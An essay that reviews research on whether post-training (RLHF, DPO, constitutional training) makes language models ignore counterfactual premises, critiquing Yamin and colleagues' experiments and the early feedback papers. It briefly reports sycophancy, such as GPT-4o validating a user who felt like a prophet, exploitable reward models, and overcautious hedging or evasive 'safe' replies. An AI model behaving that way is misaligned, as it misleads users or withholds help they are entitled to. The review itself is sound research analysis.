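# How instruction tuning and preference training affect language models' use of counterfactual premises

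## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A counterfactual premise is a statement that contradicts what a language model learned in pretraining, its first and largest stage of training, but that the answer should take as given. The question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" opens with one. To answer it, the model has to use both the text of the prompt and the facts stored in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge. When these support different answers, there is a knowledge conflict. The context answer is the one the prompt supports (Italy), and the memory answer is the one parametric knowledge supports (France).

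*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the Paris question as its leading example and names two abilities needed to answer it. Contextual override means setting aside the stored fact that the premise replaces, here that Paris is in France. A model that fails to do this answers France. Selective retrieval means still using the other stored facts that the question needs, here that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that discards everything it has stored about Paris can no longer connect the tower to the city.

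The question has a weakness as a test because Italy is the only country in the prompt, so a model could get the right answer by copying it. Two other examples from Yamin and colleagues are harder to pass by copying. The answer to "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" is Spanish, a word that does not occur in the prompt. In the other example, the premise moves New York to Canada, but the Eiffel Tower stays in France because the premise does not affect it.

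Large commercial models did badly when a premise contradicted their stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. Judging that suggestion requires a rough understanding of what those stages do.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. Post-training is the collective name for all training after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida,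 a list of dates and some stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but they used it differently because of post-training.

Instruction tuning usually comes first. Developers keep the same next-token objective but apply it to pairs of instructions and good responses, so the model learns by imitation to answer in that format. Nobody scores the model's own answers at this stage.

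Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons between responses and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want and a model can learn to exploit its flaws.

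Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Constitutional training replaces many of the human judgements with those of an AI, which critiques, revises or ranks responses according to written principles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that the original version did this to reduce the number of human labels needed to train for harmlessness, which is a different aim from factual accuracy. Lambert adds a newer stage that Yamin and colleagues do not mention, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

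None of these procedures contains a rule about facts or hypotheticals. A reward model learns whatever regularities the judgements contain. Preference training pushes the model towards answering "Italy" to the Paris question if raters prefer that answer, or towards a reminder that Paris is in France if they prefer the reminder. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the prompts, the example responses and the raters' preferences, and describing the algorithms cannot settle it.

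### Three kinds of false statement

It also depends on which kind of false statement the prompt contains. The research covers at least three, and a good assistant should treat them differently.

| Kind of false statement | Example | Response usually wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit supposition | "Suppose London were the capital of France. Where would the French president probably live?" | Reason within it: London |
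| Assertion in a supplied document | An article in the prompt describes Lionel Messi as a basketball player, and the user asks which sport he plays | Follow it if the task is to report what the article states; question it if the user wants to know about the real Messi |
| User's own mistaken belief | "I'm off to London because I want to see the capital of France. What should I visit?" | Correct it: the capital is Paris |

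Only the supposition is a counterfactual premise in the full sense, since only there has the user asked for an answer that takes the falsehood as given. (A document becomes one when the task is to answer from the document.)

Assistants often answer from texts that a search system has put in the prompt. When such a text contradicts a model's memory, it may be newer than the memory or it may be wrong, so it is not clear which the model should follow. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that insisting on the supplied text and trusting only stored knowledge can both do harm, depending on the task. Experimenters mostly use false texts because an answer that matches one is very unlikely to have come from memory.

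When a user sincerely states a mistaken belief, a model that agrees is making an error, usually called sycophancy. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. He also reports research finding that current RLHF techniques promote sycophancy, which is in tension with the claim of Yamin and colleagues. If preference training makes models more agreeable, one might expect them to accept false statements more readily. Both effects could exist, one for beliefs and the other for suppositions, but then a result about one would be weak evidence about the other.

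Many experiments use wording that doesn't clearly belong to any of the three. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: "The capital of France is London. What's the capital of France?" The user could be setting up a game, quoting a source, or mistaken, and the prompt doesn't show which, so "Paris" and "London" are both defensible answers. The paper's own benchmark deliberately varies the wording, presenting the same false fact in 19 types of phrasing, including a bare assertion, a supposition, an appeal to an authority such as the World Factbook, and a report of what somebody's brother believes.

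One of the 19 shows that the word "counterfactual" can be ambiguous. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" is a counterfactual sentence, but it does not require the reader to accept that London is the capital of France. A model that then answers "no" to the plain question whether London is the capital has arguably read the sentence correctly. In the Paris question, by contrast, the "if" applies to the question itself. The prompts that Yamin and colleagues gave to commercial models are also explicit suppositions, since they begin "Assume that" and then ask what follows. Evidence from bare assertions therefore bears only indirectly on their claim.

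Counterfactual premises also vary in length and style. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a single bare sentence saying that Messi plays basketball with a coherent passage that elaborates the same falsehood, saying that the NBA drafted him and that people celebrate his play on the court. The passage looks much more like evidence than the single sentence does.

### The claim and its four links

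Yamin and colleagues write that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback "explicitly reward consistency with memorized facts and discourage speculative deviations". They argue that this pressure biases models towards parametric knowledge even when a prompt offers a plausible counterfactual premise, and that it "likely plays a part" in their own results. They cite five earlier papers for their account of what training rewards, but for its effect on behaviour they rely on a comparison with small models that they trained from scratch without such feedback, which tended to err in the opposite direction.

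That is really four claims in a row, and each could be true or false without settling the rest.

1. Feedback rewards agreement with memorised facts.
2. Feedback penalises speculation.
3. As a result, the trained model follows counterfactual premises less than it did before.
4. This explains the failures of commercial models on counterfactual questions.

The claim that feedback rewards memorised facts is about judgements, so evidence for it should come from the instructions that raters received and the scores that reward models assign. Testing it requires a judgement between two answers to the same prompt, one that follows the context and one that follows memory. If the prompt moves Paris to Italy and asks which country Paris is in, the context answer is "Italy" and the memory answer is "France". Raters who prefer "France" when the prompt only asks where Paris is have rewarded a memorised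 fact, but this doesn't show which answer they would prefer when the prompt moves Paris to Italy. The word "reward" fits preference training but does not literally fit instruction tuning, where the claim has to mean that the example responses tend to agree with what the model has already stored.

The claim that feedback penalises "speculation" is ambiguous. The word can mean an unsupported guess that the model presents as fact, such as an invented date of birth, or a conclusion that follows from a premise everyone knows to be false. "Italy" is speculation only in the second sense. Raters could penalise invented dates without objecting to hypotheticals, in which case the studies that Yamin and colleagues cite might be right about guessing but irrelevant to the Paris example.

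Testing the claim about the trained model's behaviour requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, on the same prompts. Even a clear drop in its use of counterfactual premises would not show that raters' disapproval caused the drop. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) finds that models come to rely less on the prompt as instruction tuning goes on, and traces this to training examples in which the supplied text only repeats what the model had already stored. That explanation does not involve rater disapproval. Conversely, feedback might reward true answers to plain questions without changing how the model handles hypotheticals, because a model can learn to respond differently to "where is" and "suppose that".

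The claim about commercial models needs the most evidence. Even if post-training does make models follow premises less, the failures might have mostly other causes, such as the difficulty of chaining two facts when one of them is new, and a base model might fail just as often. Yamin and colleagues use their mildest wording here, and "plays a part" would be true even if the part were small.

### Measuring context reliance

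Most of the evidence comes as a single number, context reliance: how often a model gives the context answer in a knowledge conflict. Let C be the number of context answers over a set of conflict prompts and M the number of memory answers. Then

context reliance = C / (C + M)

Among answers that match either the prompt or the model's memory, context reliance is 1 if all match the prompt and 0 if all match memory. Du and colleagues use the same formula under the name "context-following rate". The earlier *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) defines a memorisation ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers, which equals one minus context reliance.

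Some answers match neither source. A model given the Paris question may answer "Spain", refuse to speculate, or point out that the premise is false without answering. The formula excludes all of these responses, so the ratio can mislead unless a study reports them separately.

Context reliance can mislead because it is the share of context answers among context and memory answers only, which leaves out refusals. Suppose a base model gives 60 context answers and 40 memory answers to 100 prompts, for a context reliance of 0.60. After post-training, it gives 30 context answers and 40 memory answers, and declines to answer the other 30 prompts. Context reliance has fallen to 0.43, which looks like a shift towards memory, yet the model gives no more memory answers than before. If it instead gives 30 context answers and 20 memory answers and declines 50 times, context reliance stays at 0.60 even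 though the model's behaviour has changed. Leaving out refusals matters here because we would expect a model to refuse more often if its training feedback penalises speculation.

Studies find answers that match neither source, though sometimes only a few. Pandere and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3-4B gave 0 such answers as a base model and 48 after post-training, out of 870 prompts. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of misleading texts, reports correct answers, misleading answers, abstentions and all other responses separately.

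The way a study classifies answers also matters. Pandere and colleagues let the model produce up to ten tokens and search them for either the context answer or the memory answer. Goyal and colleagues score the presence of each answer separately. These methods suit short completions better than an assistant's fuller sentences. "Paris is in France, but on your assumption the tower would stand in Italy" is a good response that contains both answers, and "Paris is not in Italy" contains the context answer but rejects it. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a yes-or-no question about each answer. They count a context answer only if the model answers yes about the false fact and no about the true one.

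A prompt can override a model's memory of a fact only if the model knows the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) asked 31 models for the same facts without any conflicting text and found that some smaller ones, including the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of a single book in the test. These models almost never answered those questions from memory when the prompt contradicted the facts, but this reflected ignorance rather than a particular willingness to follow the prompt. Researchers usually address this problem by keeping only the facts that a model gets right when nothing contradicts them. Du and colleagues sensibly apply this filter to each model separately, though a base model and its post-trained version may then be tested on somewhat different facts.

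Even a careful measurement of context reliance covers only contextual override. In most conflict prompts, the model only has to repeat a false fact stated in the prompt, so it needs no selective retrieval and could score a perfect 1 by always copying. But if asked to suppose that New York is in Canada, a model that always copied would also place the Eiffel Tower in Canada, although the premise doesn't change the tower's location.

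## The experiment that prompted the claim

Yamin and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In the second, they trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch on an invented set of facts. The two groups of models made roughly opposite errors, and the researchers' remark about feedback is an attempt to explain why.

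### The questions for GPT-4o and GPT-5

Each prompt gives a premise that one event causes another, then asks whether, given that statement, one event in a second pair would "logically cause" the other. Using the paper's sample events, the premise could be that rain causes flooding, and the question whether crop growth causes an increase in the food supply. The model may answer only yes or no, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A second version of the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers.

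The events come from chains that a language model wrote. One instruction was to give an ordinary consequence of an event, with cancer leading to death as an example. Another was to give the opposite of the normal effect, such as obesity leading to weight loss, and a third was to give a strange consequence, such as rain leading people to eat more chocolate. After an opposite or strange consequence, the chain continues with ordinary ones.

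The questions fall into four scenarios, based on how the premise relates to the model's stored knowledge. When the premise reinforced stored knowledge, accuracy was 90% or more. When it added a new link that contradicted nothing, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy was near 50%. In the fourth scenario, the premise is irrelevant and the model should ignore it.

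Accuracy therefore fell by at least 15 points even without a contradiction. A model could miss a new link because it ignored the prompt and answered from memory, or because it read the premise but was bad at combining a new fact with old ones. Factuality training could explain only the first kind of failure.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o with three passes over 160 examples in the same format. This is very little training, about 39,000 tokens, and it did not remove the weakness. They repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and found similar trends, with one exception that matters for the argument about feedback: fine-tuning made Llama less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

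### What a score near 50% can mean

Yamin and colleagues describe one of the two recurring failures in their experiments as "context-ignoring". It is tempting to read the result near 50% this way, but a model that always ignored the premise would not necessarily score 50%. Let *d* be the share of questions for which the premise changes the correct answer, and let *p* be how often the model follows the premise on those questions. If the model makes no other mistakes, then

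accuracy = 1 − *d*(1 − *p*)

If the premise changes the correct answer to every question (*d* = 1), a model that always answers from memory (*p* = 0) scores 0%, far below chance, and a model that scores 50% followed the premise half the time. If the premise changes the answer to only half the questions, the model that always answers from memory scores 50%. A model that guesses also scores 50%, whatever *d* is, and so does one that always says "no" if the correct answers are evenly split.

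Guessing can't fully explain the result, since a model that guessed throughout would have scored 50% on the reinforcing premises too. Something about the contradiction made the task harder, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether it confused the model or whether the model kept relying on prior knowledge despite the premise. Measuring context reliance would distinguish these explanations.

In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues gave models yes-or-no questions that tested counterfactual inference from formal rules. The rules were about things with nonsensical names, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. Most models still did little better than random guessing. These problems are more formal than "Assume that rain causes flooding", so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a model can do badly at counterfactual inference even when memorised facts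 don't interfere.

### Does the prompt make the expected answer clear?

In the Paris example, moving the city to Italy clearly takes it out of France, because a city is in only one country. Premises about causes are different because an event can have many effects, so a premise that gives it a new one leaves unclear which of the old ones to drop.

Two of the paper's sample pairs can be combined into the question "Assume that obesity causes weight loss. Does obesity cause bad heart health?" Someone who accepts the premise could answer "no", because losing weight is usually good for the heart, or "yes", because obesity might still damage the heart in other ways that the premise doesn't rule out. If the scoring accepts only "no", a model that answers "yes" appears to have ignored the premise, when it may have accepted it and changed fewer of its other assumptions.

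The prompt's conflicting wording adds to the difficulty. "Given this statement" and "logically" suggest that the model should answer yes only if the conclusion follows from the premise. But the prompt ends with an invitation to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which suggests that the model should also use its other knowledge. The step-by-step version omits both "Given this statement" and the invitation, so the two versions differ in more than whether the model reasons step by step.

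It's hard to say how many errors come from ambiguity in the questions. Ambiguity is probably worst when the premise contradicts stored knowledge, because the reader then has to decide how much else to change. The models also did worst on these questions. Having people answer the same questions would give some idea of how much of the drop comes from the questions themselves.

The models did badly even though the prompt explicitly invited them to extrapolate. If feedback had taught them that users dislike speculation, one might expect this invitation to help. Perhaps training made the habit of avoiding speculation too strong for one sentence to undo, or perhaps reluctance was not the problem. The yes-or-no format cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves a reluctant model no way to hedge or decline.

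### The small transformers

The second set of experiments is much cleaner. It used a synthetic knowledge graph, which is a set of invented entities joined by labelled links. An atomic fact is a single link, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. An inferred fact follows from two links in a row. For example, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, so the tower is in France. Each link is called a hop, and Paris, which connects the two, is the bridge entity. A small transformer learned facts of both kinds in pretraining and was then fine-tuned on questions with counterfactual premises. Because the facts were made up for the experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen, and no rater was involved at any stage.

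The fine-tuning questions started from only 20% of the entities in the graph. Three types of question each made up a third of the fine-tuning set and a third of the test set. The table explains the types with the paper's English examples, but the models worked with invented entities.

| What the premise changes | Example | Correct answer | Result of repeating the place named in the premise | Accuracy during fine-tuning |
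|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken there? | Spanish | "Spain", wrong | Poor at first, good later |
| Second hop | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | "Italy", correct | High at first, then falls |
| Nothing relevant | If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | "Canada", wrong | Never strong |

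The model got the second-hop questions right first, because it had learned to repeat the entity in the premise. The researchers had expected these questions to be harder than the first-hop ones. If the premise is about Paris, a first-hop question also mentions Paris, so the connection is explicit. A second-hop question might mention only the Eiffel Tower, so the model has to retrieve the fact that the tower is in Paris to connect the question to the premise.

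With more training, the model got better at the first-hop questions and worse at the second-hop ones. It may have swapped one rule for another. After a first-hop premise, the model has to look up a further fact about the named entity (Spain, therefore Spanish), whereas after a second-hop premise it has to answer with the named entity itself. A model that applies either rule everywhere will do well on one type of question and badly on the other. An average over all three types could hide this, since a gain on one can cancel a loss on another.

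The model never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, even though they made up a third of the questions it was fine-tuned on. So it had learned to combine the premise with stored facts, but not to tell when the premise was relevant.

Fine-tuning in itself was not the problem. The obvious alternative explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning of any sort makes a small model forget what it knew. To check this, the experiment included a second fine-tuning task, in which the model had to write out the intermediate links and entities before answering an ordinary factual question. Its accuracy on new questions reached 100%.

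However, this check can't show whether the model lost the facts or kept them but failed to use them. Writing out intermediate links rehearses the stored facts, while counterfactual fine-tuning trains the model to answer against them. Yamin and colleagues lean towards the view that the model lost some of the facts, and they hypothesize that learning to override facts makes forgetting worse.

The researchers also tried mixing the counterfactual questions into pretraining, with additions covering 20% of the links in the graph. In one version, these questions looked like any other training data, and in the other, a special token marked each of them. Accuracy on the worst of the three question types approached 100% in both versions, but it rose faster with the token. The same kind of small network can therefore learn all three types, including the irrelevant premises that the fine-tuned model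 could not handle. However, counterfactual data in pretraining can harm performance on ordinary factual tasks, according to the paper.

### From two experiments to a claim about feedback

The argument that connects these results to feedback is short:

1. Small transformers that never received human or AI feedback over-use the premise after fine-tuning on counterfactual questions.
2. Commercial models mainly fail when the premise contradicts what they have stored, which suggests that they under-use it.
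3. Commercial models are, in the paper's words, "likely to undergo significant factuality training", and the small transformers did not.
4. That training therefore probably accounts for the difference.

This is a carefully worded and reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments do little to support it over competing hypotheses. The argument includes no comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. The third step is an assumption about training, and OpenAI has not described that training in enough detail to check it. Even if the assumption is right, the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

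The small synthetic models differ from commercial ones in both scale and training data. All the synthetic experiments together took 72 hours of computing time on graphics processors, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model needs. The small models learned from an artificial graph, whereas the commercial models learned from natural language, in which a fact like the location of Paris appears repeatedly in different words. That repetition alone might make a fact hard to override, even without feedback from raters.

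The tasks also differ. The small models had to name an entity, so they could repeat the one in the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 could answer only yes or no. If a commercial model had the same tendency to copy the entity in the premise, these questions would not have revealed it in the same form.

The most serious problem is that the small models' over-use of the premise came from the counterfactual fine-tuning. They had just trained on questions in which two premises out of three changed the answer, so it isn't surprising that they learned to rely on the premise. GPT-5 and the ordinary GPT-4o had no such training immediately before the test. Recent practice on counterfactual questions could therefore explain the difference that Yamin and colleagues attribute to factuality training.

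Their own pretraining result supports the same conclusion. The small transformers that saw counterfactual questions during pretraining also received no feedback, yet they got nearly everything right and did not over-use the premise. In these experiments, over-use depended on when the models saw the counterfactual questions, so it is not a transformer's default behavior without training for factual accuracy.

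The fine-tuned GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on counterfactual questions, and it does not seem to have lost accuracy on irrelevant premises as the small models did. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for its explanation. However, 160 examples may have been too few to change a model of that size much.

The Llama 3.1 8B result is harder to reconcile with the claim. The model got worse on irrelevant premises after fine-tuning, which the paper says mirrors the small transformers. The appendix calls the model only "Llama 3.1 8B", but Meta released both a base and an instruction-tuned version. If the experiment used the instruction-tuned version, a model that had gone through post-training drifted in the same direction as models that had not, which weakens the contrast in the paper's argument. If it used the base version, a model without that training showed much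 the same pattern as GPT-4o, so factuality training can't be needed to produce it. Neither possibility refutes the claim, because accuracy on yes-or-no questions could fall for reasons other than over-use of the premise, and "similar trends" is a loose description. But neither supports it, and testing both versions would have provided the comparison that the paper lacks.

The experiments establish narrower findings. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did much worse on these prompts when the premise contradicted stored knowledge than when it agreed, and a small amount of fine-tuning did not solve this problem for GPT-4o. In a setting where the authors controlled every fact, models fine-tuned on counterfactual questions learned shortcuts, while models that saw the same kind of question mixed into pretraining learned the task. The authors acknowledge that this setting is simple, with premises that change one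 link and questions that need only two hops.

### Later and parallel work

There appears to be no published replication of the experiments and no reply to the remark about feedback. *Code over Words* (2026) lists the paper in its references as *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*.

Other groups have found similar failures on different tasks. In *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?*, Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 1,800 logic problems they had built and on other datasets. The models consistently did worse when the context conflicted with their stored knowledge. The drop for GPT-4o and GPT-5 is therefore less likely to come only from one awkward prompt, but these results don't establish whether the cause is pretraining, post-training or the difficulty of the task.

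*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gives some reason to take the difficulty seriously. The paper gave models updated facts that conflicted with their stored ones, then tested them on multi-step reasoning problems in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Models could do worse with the updates than without them, and their performance fell further as they received more. This was partly because they failed to take in the new facts, as one would expect if they were biased towards memorised ones. But they also reasoned badly when they had taken in the new facts, which a preference among raters for memorised facts would not explain.

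## What the feedback and constitutional studies rewarded and measured

Yamin and colleagues base their account of what feedback rewards on five papers from 2020 to 2022, two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepMind. These papers helped establish the methods developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They also describe, some in much more detail than others, what the people or AI systems judging the responses had to look for. If feedback explicitly rewards agreement with memorised facts and discourages speculation, the judges' instructions should include criteria for both.

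### Summaries of Reddit posts

The oldest of the five papers, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), deals only with summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They used the comparisons for RLHF on language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

The instructions to raters listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy meant that the summary contained the same information as the post. Under separate, stricter instructions for scoring summaries from 1 to 7, a summary that added anything to the post or contradicted it, even slightly, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Neither definition of accuracy required the post itself to be true.

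These raters were therefore rewarding summaries that followed the context. A language model's stored facts could rarely conflict with a post, since about two thirds of the posts were about relationships and the model has no stored facts about the strangers involved. But even if a post did conflict with stored facts, for example by placing Paris in Italy, a summary that placed it in France would contradict the post and lose marks.

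The raters also scored summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and here something closer to a conflict came up. They gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, but only 5.54 to the reference summaries that came with the dataset. The researchers were surprised and looked at 20 cases in which the reference summary had lost by three points or more. In ten of them, it contained information that the article did not. The researchers think the reference summaries came from highlights on the news sites, so the extra information was probably true. Raters marked it down all the same, which is close to the opposite of rewarding consistency with known facts. (Thirteen of the 20 summaries left out a key point, so the added information was not the only reason for the low scores.)

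The reward models learned to be sensitive to details such as who did what. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

Raters sometimes tolerated unsupported inferences more than the instructions suggest. In one post, a woman worries that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry about the mother who left her. According to one summary, she had doubts about trying on dresses, though she never says so explicitly. The other summary was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of the seven raters chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case to illustrate how accuracy and coverage can conflict, so it doesn't show how often raters chose this way.

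The study supports the idea that feedback can penalise speculation, meaning guesses about something the author never wrote, but none of the tests involved an explicit supposition.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a much wider range of requests. They started with OpenAI's base model, GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs, mostly for prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted.

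Most of these prompts were not factual questions. About 46% were requests to generate text, and one example in the paper is a request for a story about a bear that makes friends with a seal. About 12% were open questions, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text. Raters who reward a good story are not rewarding agreement with facts, though writing fiction is not quite the same as reasoning from a false premise.

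Under the published rating instructions, a truthful output for tasks like summarisation should use only information from the input. Outputs should also not make clearly false claims about the world. If a user asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the output should refute the premise rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

Of everything in the five papers, the Clinton instruction is the closest to a rule that raters should prefer stored knowledge over the prompt. But the user in this example mistakenly believes the false premise and does not ask the model to suppose it, so almost everyone would want a correction. The same instructions allow invention when the task calls for it. A model may make up a context when asked to write an email to Socrates, but should not invent a prior engagement when asked to reply to a given email.

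Another problem with citing these instructions as evidence of what training rewards is that they come from the final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When the same contractors labelled the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user first. The contractors still considered truthfulness, but for the Paris question, putting helpfulness first means reasoning from the premise.

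### InstructGPT's truthfulness scores

One of the researchers' two measures of truthfulness was how often a model made up information in tasks where the answer should come only from the input. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT stayed within the supplied text more often, which if anything suggests that training increased its use of the context.

The other measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that test for common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The plain prompt contains six sample questions and answers. The cautious prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

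| Model | True, plain prompt | True and informative, plain prompt | True, cautious prompt | True and informative, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-3 trained on example responses | 51.5% | 27.1% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 81.5% | 49.4% |

The difference between "true" and "true and informative" is the share of answers that avoid a falsehood without telling the user anything, such as "I have no comment". With the plain prompt, this share was 24% for the model trained only to imitate example responses, but about 2% for InstructGPT. If preference training had made the model generally reluctant to commit to an answer, we would expect InstructGPT's share to be the higher one. With the cautious prompt, the share rose to 32% for InstructGPT and 34% for the original GPT-3, so both models became cautious when instructed to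 be.

The higher TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence that feedback rewards agreement with memorised facts. People often repeat common myths in writing, so a model may well have memorised those too. The benchmark's designers also chose some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. To do well, a model has to give the correct answer even when its training text often contained a different one.

TruthfulQA also excludes counterfactual premises almost by definition. The cautious prompt instructs the model to interpret each question "literally, and as a question about the real world". A model could improve on such questions without getting worse at questions about an imaginary world.

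Another set of results looks more favourable to Yamin and colleagues. Training with feedback initially made the largest model worse at reading comprehension. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model answers from a supplied passage, GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the expected answer, but only 43.7 after reinforcement learning. On DROP, which requires some reasoning about a passage, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1. A model that relied less on the text in its prompt might well produce results like these.

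But a change in how the model phrased its answers could also explain much of the fall in scores, since a full sentence overlaps less with a short expected answer than a bare phrase does. InstructGPT, whose training mixed in some of the original pretraining text, scored 59.9 on SQuAD 2.0. When the prompt also included four other passages with questions and answers, it scored 69.9, about the same as GPT-3's 69.8 under the same conditions. On DROP, examples closed most but not all of the gap. A few examples would be unlikely to restore a lost ability or willingness to use a passage so fully. The passages also weren't altered to contradict the model's memory, so a low score does not mean that it answered from memory.

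### Eating socks and firing at pumpkins

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe about the benefits. GPT-3 also went along with the question. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT accepted such premises because few of its training prompts contained them.

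This counts against the claim in two ways. First, the model wrongly followed the prompt instead of relying on its stored knowledge, whereas Yamin and colleagues expect post-training to make models favour stored knowledge over the prompt. Second, if false premises were rare in the training data, raters had few opportunities to reward or penalise how the model handled them. Any effect on counterfactual questions would have to come from what the model learned on other prompts.

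The other mistake was excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely. They suspect the hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may then have preferred hedged responses, and the reward model learned this preference.

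The pumpkin question is among the strongest evidence in the five papers that feedback can discourage speculation. It is a hypothetical, but it doesn't change any facts about the world, so a model that answers it confidently is relying on memory. A habit of hedging would make the model less willing to give that answer too. Hedging would therefore lead to more refusals and vague responses to counterfactual questions, but not necessarily to more answers of "France". The pumpkin question is also a single prompt chosen to illustrate the problem, and the researchers did not count how often the problem occurred or test their explanation.

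### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave raters much more freedom. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each step. For the helpfulness data, they had to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training.

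The researchers mostly let raters decide what helpful and harmless meant. They state in a footnote that they did not focus explicitly on honesty or truthfulness, because they expected other techniques to work better for that than human feedback alone. This makes the paper a strange citation for Yamin and colleagues' claim that feedback explicitly rewards consistency with memorised facts, even if the word "honest" might seem to support it.

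Training improved the larger models' truthfulness scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size. The larger models also did better than their base versions on every general benchmark in the study except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If training mainly strengthened the use of memorised facts, TriviaQA scores would probably have improved too. The exception is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a small change in how a model words its answers can affect the score.

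Bai and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces "safe" responses that don't address what the user needs. If the harmlessness data taught a model this habit, it might also refuse counterfactual questions that are unusual but innocent. However, raters would have taught it to refuse because of harm, not because a premise contradicted a fact, and none of the study's benchmarks tests for this effect.

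### Constitutional AI and Sparrow

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, introduced constitutional training. The researchers started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, then used an AI's judgements, guided by written principles, to train it to be harmless.

The principles concern mainly harm, such as whether a response is toxic or encourages illegal behaviour. A counterfactual answer such as "The Eiffel Tower would stand in Italy" does neither of these things. The researchers also wanted the assistant to be less evasive and to explain its objections to a harmful request instead of just declining to engage. That goal doesn't support the idea that constitutional training discouraged answers to difficult questions in general.

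Human feedback still determined what counted as helpful, and the researchers collected it with the same process as Bai and colleagues. Both Anthropic papers therefore depend on raters choosing the better answer with little guidance about truth, so they are not really independent evidence about memorised facts.

DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) dealt most explicitly with factual support. Its assistant, Sparrow, could write a search query before answering. A program sent the query to Google and added a page's title and a fragment of its text to Sparrow's prompt. The interface could show people the same fragment as evidence.

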